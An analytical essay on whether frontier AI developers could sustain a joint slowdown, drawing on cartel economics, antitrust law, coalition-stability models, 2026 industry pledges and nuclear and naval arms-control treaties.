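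When a cartel restricts only one thing, its members compete on others. Before 1978, when the US government controlled air fares, airlines competed with better meals and more frequent flights. Developers under a limit on pretraining loss would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter models despite the limit (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

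AI companies' models are harder to compare than tonnes of cement. OpenAI's loss figures come from predicting its own internal code, which rivals don't have, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and averages a loss of 0.8 per token, its total loss is 80. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 80 tokens averages 1.0 and looks much weaker. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

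Small errors would still matter, because OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches its unknown minimum. The next transformation is expected when loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, so an error of 0.02 would be a third of that distance.

Developers could also cheat by raising a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, and the model appears to be far inside the limit. An auditor would notice that, but might find it hard to tell whether a developer had honestly chosen a new training method that happened to raise the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train models further to bring out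 hidden abilities.

Even an honest company would accumulate better algorithms that it wasn't allowed to use, much as a cartel's members accumulate idle factories. Idle factories can help a cartel because members can punish a cheater by flooding the market, but unused algorithms make cheating more tempting because a defector could make months of progress in one training run. Anyone who stole the algorithms could do the same. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a temporary delay buys time and companies could amend a flawed standard later. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

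Other quantities might fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. Embedded evaluators would monitor the figures. Of these measures, the division of computing power most resembles a production quota, but a company could relabel capability research as safety research.

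An evaluator may be unable to share everything it learns with the other members. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could speed up other developers. A rival that received only those conclusions would have to take them on trust, much as AC-Treuhand's clients did with their auditor's totals. The rival would be relying on METR's judgment as well as its honesty, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

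### When a defector may win for good

The cartel formulas assume that every defection leads to a price war in which the defector loses its advantage. An AI developer might keep its advantage, especially if its new model speeds up its own research. Suppose that in the price-competition model, a defector has a probability w of keeping the whole market forever. The critical discount factor becomes

(1 − 1/n)/(1 − w),

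which reaches 1 when w is 1/n. Beyond that point, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. The limit on w is 50% for two developers, 20% for five and 10% for ten. A perfectly patient member of a group of five is choosing between a certain fifth of the market and a chance w of all of it.

Restraint also makes a catastrophe less likely, which gives AI developers a reason to cooperate that cartel members lack. Suppose defecting has a probability q of causing a catastrophe that leaves the defector with nothing, and keeping the agreement avoids this risk. The limit on w then rises to 1/(n(1 − q)). With five developers, the limit rises from 20% to 25% if q is 20%, and to 40% if q is 50%. Shared danger can therefore offset the incentive to defect for a lasting lead, but only if the danger is large and the developers believe in it.

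Members of real cartels rarely had a chance of permanent victory and never risked catastrophe, so the data on cartels don't show the effect of either. The five years that cartels last on average are therefore poor evidence of how long a restraint agreement would last. The effect of the number of members is better supported, because extra members reduce each one's share of the benefits in all of these versions.

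### What the law allows

American antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or simply reduce output. Courts judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Competitors can usually do safety research together, help write technical standards, and lobby jointly for new laws.

An agreement to develop technology more slowly is legally riskier. In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology they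 consider dangerous.

That difference may not be enough in an American court. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A standard that sets the tests a model must pass before release would probably be easier to defend than a promise not to train a better model before March. A loss limit tied to a safety milestone has features of both.

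Developers could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit on its own, because the law forbids agreements but not similar behaviour. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could use individually. But sharing figures, inspecting each other and threatening to retaliate all help to maintain restraint, and prosecutors look for these same practices as evidence of a cartel.

The companies have said little about this in public. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He is clearly right about OpenAI's own precautions, but less clearly so about a joint limit. Amodei wants frontier companies to coordinate, with the government's help, on both safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.

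Government encouragement doesn't by itself make an agreement legal. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity from antitrust law. The White House Accord therefore gives firms little protection from antitrust claims if they jointly limit training. Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. A law that imposed the same limit on every firm would avoid the problem, because obeying a law isn't an agreement between competitors. Such a law could also bind a maverick firm that wouldn't join a voluntary agreement.

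### Does pacing protect the incumbents?

Cartels have often sought laws to keep competitors out, and critics suspect AI companies of the same motive. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who says that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and then shut others out. He adds that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

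Incumbents could gain from slowing down together even without excluding anyone, because they would spend less on training new models while continuing to sell existing ones. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule in the autumn while it postponed a training run.

The best reply is that a limit on the most capable models mainly restricts the companies that build them. If a law stops everyone at the leader's present level, a startup a year behind can keep improving until it catches up, just as firms outside a cartel can expand while its members hold back. The leaders then lose the technical advantage that lets them charge more. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes using a federal law to weaken companies' liability for harm or to stop states from passing stricter rules. An industry looking only for protection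 would be more likely to ask for both.

Whether the charge is fair depends on how a law treats small companies. A company with revenue of $10 billion can easily pay for a $10 million audit, but one with revenue of $5 million cannot. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would spare the small company until it reached the frontier. It would then have to pay the full cost of compliance and would be banned from overtaking the incumbents, which would still have their customers, data and chips. A permanent limit would therefore protect the incumbents much more than a delay of a few months would.

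## How many developers must join for an agreement to hold?

The cartel formulas assume a fixed set of members and determine whether each will keep its promise. But a developer can also refuse to join, or leave openly instead of cheating. An agreement without outside enforcement therefore holds only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

### Stable from inside and outside

The standard definition of a stable coalition comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark's *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), which studied a cartel operating alongside independent firms. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied both conditions to environmental treaties, since no world government can make a country sign one.

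Suppose there are ten developers. Each developer that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A developer on its own would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it races. A coalition decides as a group and holds back only if its members gain by it.

| Members of the coalition | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold back? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
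| Each member gets | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Each outsider gets | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | – |
| A member that leaves gets | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The stable coalition has four members, which is also Schelling's k, the smallest group that gains by restraint. If one of the four left, the other three would each give up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would go back to racing and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would drop from 4 to 1.5. In a coalition of five, any member would gain by leaving, going from 1.5 to 4, because the remaining four would still hold back. Larger coalitions shrink in the same way until four members are left. Those four get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, although all ten would get 6.5 if everyone held back.

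The model does not determine which four developers join. Each developer would rather be one of the six that stay out, so they face a game of chicken over membership.

### Large coalitions that achieve little

The stable coalition grows if holding back costs more, but there is then less to gain.

| Cost of holding back | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain from that coalition | Total gain if all ten hold back |
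|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten developers join only when full cooperation would benefit them little more than no cooperation. Barrett found this pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A member stays because the others would abandon the agreement if that member left, and they would abandon it only if it brought them little benefit.

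Letting developers choose how much to slow down doesn't help much. Suppose a developer that slows down by an amount x loses x²/2 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of x. An outsider chooses x = 1, and each member of a coalition of s developers chooses x = s. With ten developers, a member of a coalition of three gets 11.5, the same as it would get by leaving. A member of a coalition of four gets 14, but would get 15.5 by leaving. The largest stable coalition therefore has three members, and this is also true with more than ten developers. Without a coalition each developer gets 9.5, and with all ten cooperating each would get 50.

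These models leave out most of what holds real agreements together, and the replies to Barrett put some of it back.

### Threats, penalties and rewards

Members that interact repeatedly can threaten to punish any developer that leaves. If the other nine would respond to a departure by racing forever, a developer that leaves the full coalition earns 9 once and nothing afterwards, while one that stays earns 6.5 every round. Staying is better for any developer with a discount factor above 0.28. But the other nine would each lose 5.5 per round by carrying out the threat, so they would rather forgive the leaver, and the leaver can foresee this. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a version with repeated play in which members can't use threats they would all prefer to drop, and large coalitions again achieve little.

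A milder punishment can be more believable. The developer that left the agreement returns and holds back for a round while three of the others race. Those three get 7 each, slightly more than usual, so they have no reason to cancel the punishment. The returning developer gets 3.5, which is low enough to deter it from leaving if its discount factor is above 0.83. In an AI race, however, this punishment means that three developers act dangerously in response to one that did.

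Members can also penalise outsiders. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum price on carbon emissions should charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without such a price. In his simulations, clubs without a penalty fell apart, but tariffs of a few per cent were enough to sustain wide membership at a modest carbon price. At a price of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff was too weak. In the example with ten developers, a member gains 2.5 by leaving the full coalition, so any penalty above 2.5 would keep everyone in.

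A penalty gives outsiders a reason to join an agreement only if the penalty ends when they join. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chip controls may make a slowdown safer for American companies by slowing Chinese ones, but they don't encourage China to sign an agreement if it would face the same controls after signing.

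A members-only reward worth more than 2.5 would also keep all ten in the agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco suggested shared research as such a reward. Rewards take more resources than penalties, because every member has to receive one, while a penalty that deters everyone from leaving never has to be imposed.

AI companies already compete for recruits, and Amodei describes how this can spread responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could well spread outside evaluation or better safety reports. It seems less likely to spread a six-month delay, because a company would lose far more from the delay than it would gain from a few recruits.

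### Waiting until enough have joined

A participation threshold is the number or share of developers that must join before an agreement binds anyone. Suppose the threshold in the example is all ten. A developer that signs gets 6.5 if the other nine also sign. If they don't, the agreement never starts and the developer loses nothing by having signed. A developer that refuses gets 0. The threshold turns the dilemma into an assurance problem like the stag hunt, but safer, because no developer can end up holding back alone.

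A high threshold gives a veto to every developer needed to reach it. If each of ten developers is independently willing to sign with probability 90%, an agreement that requires all ten will take effect only 35% of the time. Requiring nine raises this to 74%, and requiring eight raises it to 93%. But lower thresholds let some developers stay out, and every developer would like to be one of them.

A veto is also worth money. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries, needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001. That left 64%, and Russia had 17%, so the treaty couldn't start without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. (The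 nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which needs 44 named states, has never come into force.)

Kyoto's threshold got the treaty started but did little to keep countries in it. Canada withdrew in 2011 and paid no penalty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined. It also banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members' costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit, since each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest. But substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available at a reasonable price, and nobody can offer a company a similar substitute for the next AI model it gives up.

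A threshold can also lack credibility. Suppose an agreement needs seven developers and only six sign. The six would get 2.5 each by going ahead with the agreement and 0 by abandoning it, so they are likely to go ahead. A developer that expects this will stay out, because it gets 6 as an outsider and only 3.5 as the seventh member. The threshold works only if signatories would let the agreement fail when too few developers join.

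### Thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related idea in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten people could contribute to a common fund, and everyone suffered a large loss if the total fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when it could lie anywhere in a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss affected cooperation much less. Players who know the threshold can see that their own contribution may be the one that saves the group. If the threshold is unknown, giving slightly less only makes the loss slightly more likely, so each player again has an incentive to rely on the others' contributions.

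AI developers are in the second position, because nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would give them a clear threshold. But a negotiated threshold doesn't mark the point where catastrophe begins, so a developer that crosses it slightly may suffer no consequences.

In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and a game in which each player would want to contribute once enough others did, but the best possible result was lower. Groups did significantly better in the second game, yet many kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators might make the same mistake with AI if they pass up a modest agreement that everyone has reason to keep for a more ambitious one that everyone breaks.

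### When one member is enough

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can obtain a public good if one member values it enough to provide it alone. If one of the ten developers had four times as much to lose from a catastrophe, it would gain 4 from its restraint and give up 3.5. It would hold back whatever the others did, and they would benefit even if they did not hold back. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small."

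Before joining the Montreal Protocol, the American government estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would exceed the costs even if no other country made cuts.

Olson's point about large members applies less well to companies in an AI race. A large company has more to lose from a catastrophe, but it usually also has more customers to lose to a rival. And if the danger depends mainly on the most capable system anywhere, one developer's restraint achieves little while others are close behind. A government is closer to Olson's large member, because it bears the harm to its whole population and can slow several companies at once.

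### What should an AI threshold count?

The simplest rule is to count the developers that join. This gives a company far behind the frontier as much weight as Anthropic, so six such companies could meet a threshold of six. Companies could also change the count by merging or splitting.

A threshold based on share of computing power is harder to manipulate, since AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. But even a high threshold can leave out important developers. The leading American companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese companies, or 94% of the two groups' total, so they could pass a 90% threshold without any Chinese member. The threshold also determines which companies have a veto. At 80%, any company with more than a fifth of the total could block the agreement by refusing to join.

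Capability fits the danger best, because a slowdown has to include every developer that could catch up while it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. But capability is also the hardest of the three to measure. The rankings described at the start put Google third when they used benchmarks and first when they used votes.

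The best threshold for starting an agreement depends on whether the risk comes from all developers or only from the most capable system. If every developer adds risk, an agreement that covers 90% of the activity removes most of it, so it is reasonable to require that members hold a minimum share of computing power. If only the most capable system matters, the agreement should start when every developer within about a year of the frontier has joined, however small their share. A negotiator who wasn't sure could require both. The Kyoto and Montreal protocols also combined two conditions, a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions or chemical use.

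### What people signed in 2026

AI companies and their employees made several joint statements between July and December 2026. In some they asked for restraint, and in others for controls, meaning checks on whether a company's models and staff behave as intended. Controls can reveal a reason to slow down, but a company with excellent controls can still race its competitors.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks for neither. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm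 than good, but prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge helps somewhat in an assurance problem, where each developer needs to know that the others are willing to coordinate. But employees' signatures are weak evidence of what their employers will do. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI's response that "at some point in the future" AI progress may speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

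The company leaders went further on 12 September, when Amodei published his three-step plan. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. They didn't all promise the same thing. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, which is a control. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would restrain only releases and leave the most capable systems inside the companies.

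Anthropic adopted the evaluators in Amodei's plan immediately and on its own, but the plan leaves limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the plan was a bid for regulatory capture. Refusing wouldn't prove that, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down can still have good reasons not to go first.

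### Pledges that wait for each other

A developer that promises to hold back if enough others do is setting its own participation threshold. Such promises can fail even when all their conditions could be met together. Suppose developer A will hold back if one other does, B if two others do, C if three others do, and D and E if all four others do. If all five start holding back on the same day, every condition is met, but if each waits for the others to go first, none of them will start.

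Now suppose E also requires the Chinese companies to join. E drops out, which leaves D with three partners instead of four, so D drops out too. C then has only two partners and drops out, followed by B, which has one, and A, which has none. All five promises fail, although only E added a condition.

Conditional pledges need to specify who must join, by when, and what counts as restraint. Anthropic's policy on pausing gives no date by which rivals should match it. OpenAI's statement of 30 November on keeping control of superintelligence didn't specify how many other companies must agree to it or what would happen if they did.

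A pledge can also depend on a test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together if any model fails. In the first of its four versions, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under set conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

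In the version with one auditor, all members must stop if any member's model fails, so a larger group would stop more often. If each model has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a pause is 19% with two developers and 47% with six. A developer that is behind might welcome its own model failing, because that would halt the leader. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the others to pause only if their models are at least as capable as the one that failed.

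### The White House accord

On 29 September, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign.

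According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't define who counts as independent. It also doesn't specify what the directors must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, which is when these controls could lead a company to restrain itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

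CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then a process for monitoring alignment, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

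All five American companies at or near the frontier signed, as Barrett's result would predict for an agreement that requires little of its members. A model that breaks into other people's systems is bad for business, so good controls are partly in a company's own interest, and each company can adopt them without waiting for the others. Their signing is therefore poor evidence that they would also sign a limit on training.

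The accord could still make such a limit easier to reach, because auditors who already work inside five rival companies could later check whether each is keeping to an agreed pace. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, sells chips to most of the industry. If it promised to supply only companies that had joined, it would penalise outsiders more than any other signatory could. The accord does not ask for such a promise, which would also raise antitrust problems.

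### A treaty that starts with two members

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the most demanding of these documents. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research towards superintelligence, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Without that ban, a 10^24 FLOP training run two years from now would produce a model as capable as a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run does today.

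| | Who joined | Restraint | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,171 employees | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes |
| White House accord, September | Six companies | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's statement, November | OpenAI | Only if it expected to lose control | No |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Nobody yet | Yes | Yes |

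The treaty's members would be countries. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to follow the rules, but only a few to have a say in changing them. This would give a veto to each of the two countries that matter most without giving one to all 190 governments.

Scher and colleagues propose using rewards and penalties to bring in other states. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions if necessary, and members could also disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence. These measures are much stronger than a tariff, and the chip controls would also make it harder for an outsider to gain ground while members held back. Scher and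 colleagues expect that the two leaders could attract nearly every other state.

The first two members remain a problem because neither the United States nor China can be forced to join, and either could end a two-member agreement by leaving. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They therefore propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grows. Members would give up little in the early stages, so attracting them should be easy. Barrett's result suggests that the difficulty will come later, when members must give up something they would rather keep.

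## What does arms control between two powers and among many show?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with two governments and add others later. Governments have made both two-party and larger agreements to limit warships and nuclear weapons. The table lists eight of these agreements.

| Treaty and year of signing | Members | Limits | What it limited | How members checked | What became of it |
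|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five | Unequal | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Three at first, now over 120 | Equal | All nuclear tests except underground ones | Their own sensors | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 190 | Unequal | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | In force |
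| SALT I, 1972 | Two | Unequal | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| INF, 1987 | Two | Equal | Medium-range missiles based on land | Inspections until 2001 | The US left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Two, then five | Equal | Long-range weapons and their warheads | Inspections and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Over 180 signatories | Equal | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force |
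| New START, 2010 | Two | Equal | Long-range weapons and their warheads | Inspections and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

All four treaties that began with two members have ended, while two of those with more members are still in force. The treaties that lasted required much less of their strongest members, so this difference doesn't mean that large groups keep their promises better.

### Treaties between two powers

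The SALT I agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 on land and could have up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union kept about 1,600 and could have up to 950. The United States accepted the lower numbers because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile, and the agreement limited neither. Both sides then added warheads, much as AI developers under a limit on pretraining would put more effort into later training. Congress still disliked the unequal numbers and asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

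The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The Soviet Union had more, so it destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each (under the treaty's own counting rules) and 1,600 missiles and bombers each. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union broke up, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries instead of one. The treaty couldn't take effect until December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give theirs up.

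New START went further. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, but American officials judged that it stayed close to the limits. The limits therefore lasted longer than the inspections, perhaps only because satellites could still show large violations.

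### The power outside the treaty

A treaty between two powers doesn't bind a third, and the third can make the treaty less attractive to both. While the INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having medium-range missiles on land, China built a large force of them. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned about 95% of China's land-based missiles. When Donald Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave, he blamed both Russia and China.

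The United States' legal reason for leaving the treaty was Russia's conduct alone. It had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and the other NATO members came to agree, though Russia said the missile's range was under 500 km. The United States had also tolerated China's missiles for many years before Russia's violation, which suggests that China wasn't a sufficient reason to leave.

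Russia's violation was probably the immediate cause of the INF Treaty's end, but the missiles of countries outside the treaty gave both the United States and Russia a reason to let it go. China probably made the treaty less worth saving for the United States. In 2024 the US Army took a new launcher, which the treaty would have banned, to the Philippines, within range of China. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were building missiles of the kind the treaty banned, and the United States and Russia invited every other country to join the ban, without success.

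Even weak outsiders can undermine arms control between two powers. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, because it wanted to defend itself against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have cut both sides' warheads further.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026), Trump did not respond. Some American politicians argued that an extension would have made it harder to respond to China's build-up. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

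Trump wants an arms control treaty that includes China. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons. They also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The same words appear in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which Britain and France also joined, and in an American-Soviet statement of 1985. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty two years after their statement, while the five-power statement led to no treaty.

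China refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The American and Russian stockpiles are roughly 3,700 and 4,400. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. The table applies three simple rules to the current stockpiles.

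| Rule | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps 4,400 | Keeps 3,700 | Keeps 620 |
| Everyone cuts by half | Destroys 2,200 | Destroys 1,850 | Destroys 310 |
| Everyone may have 1,000 | Destroys 3,400 | Destroys 2,700 | May build 380 |

A freeze or a proportional cut leaves China with a sixth as many nuclear warheads as the United States. An equal ceiling requires the United States and Russia to give up most of their warheads while China expands its arsenal.

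Adding China would also lead to demands to include other countries. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia insists on counting the British and French arsenals, while France said in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. China might in turn want limits on India, and India on Pakistan.

### Two rivals at once

Equal limits are harder to justify among three rivals than between two. Between two, each side can match everything that threatens it. Among three, suppose that A wants at least as many weapons as B and C together, and B wants at least as many as A and C together. Then

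A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C,

and adding the two gives C ≤ 0. Both can have what they want only if the third country is disarmed. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich argued in 2022 that this makes a world of three nuclear powers less stable than one of two.

Americans disagree about whether their country needs to match both Russia and China. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress concluded that the United States had to prepare for two nuclear peers, and that its existing plans weren't enough. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the same year that the United States didn't need more nuclear weapons than its rivals combined to deter them.

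Much of this disagreement is about what the weapons are for. Suppose the United States wants to aim two warheads at each of a rival's 400 missile silos. It needs 800 warheads for one such rival and 1,600 for two, which is above New START's limit. If the United States instead needs only 200 warheads to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, a second rival raises that number by at most 200, and perhaps not at all. AI developers that want to be ahead of everyone are in the first position, because each new rival is another one to beat, while developers that want only to avoid a catastrophe don't need to match their rivals' combined strength.

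### Treaties among many

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best example of a group that agreed to stay unequal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. It accepted partly because the United States could easily have outbuilt it, and partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. (American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew that it would settle for 60%.)

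The powers then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The 1930 London treaty closed this gap for the three largest navies, but France and Italy didn't accept its main limits. It therefore included an escalator clause, which let a member build more if an outsider's construction threatened its security. An AI agreement could use a similar clause to let its members speed up when a holdout came close to catching up. The clause would make joining less risky, but a member that wanted to race could also use it as an excuse.

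Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan demanded equality. When the demand was refused, Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing, and the limits stopped applying to it at the end of 1936. The unequal limits had held for about 14 years, almost as long as New START's equal ones, but they failed once Japan was no longer willing to accept a lower limit.

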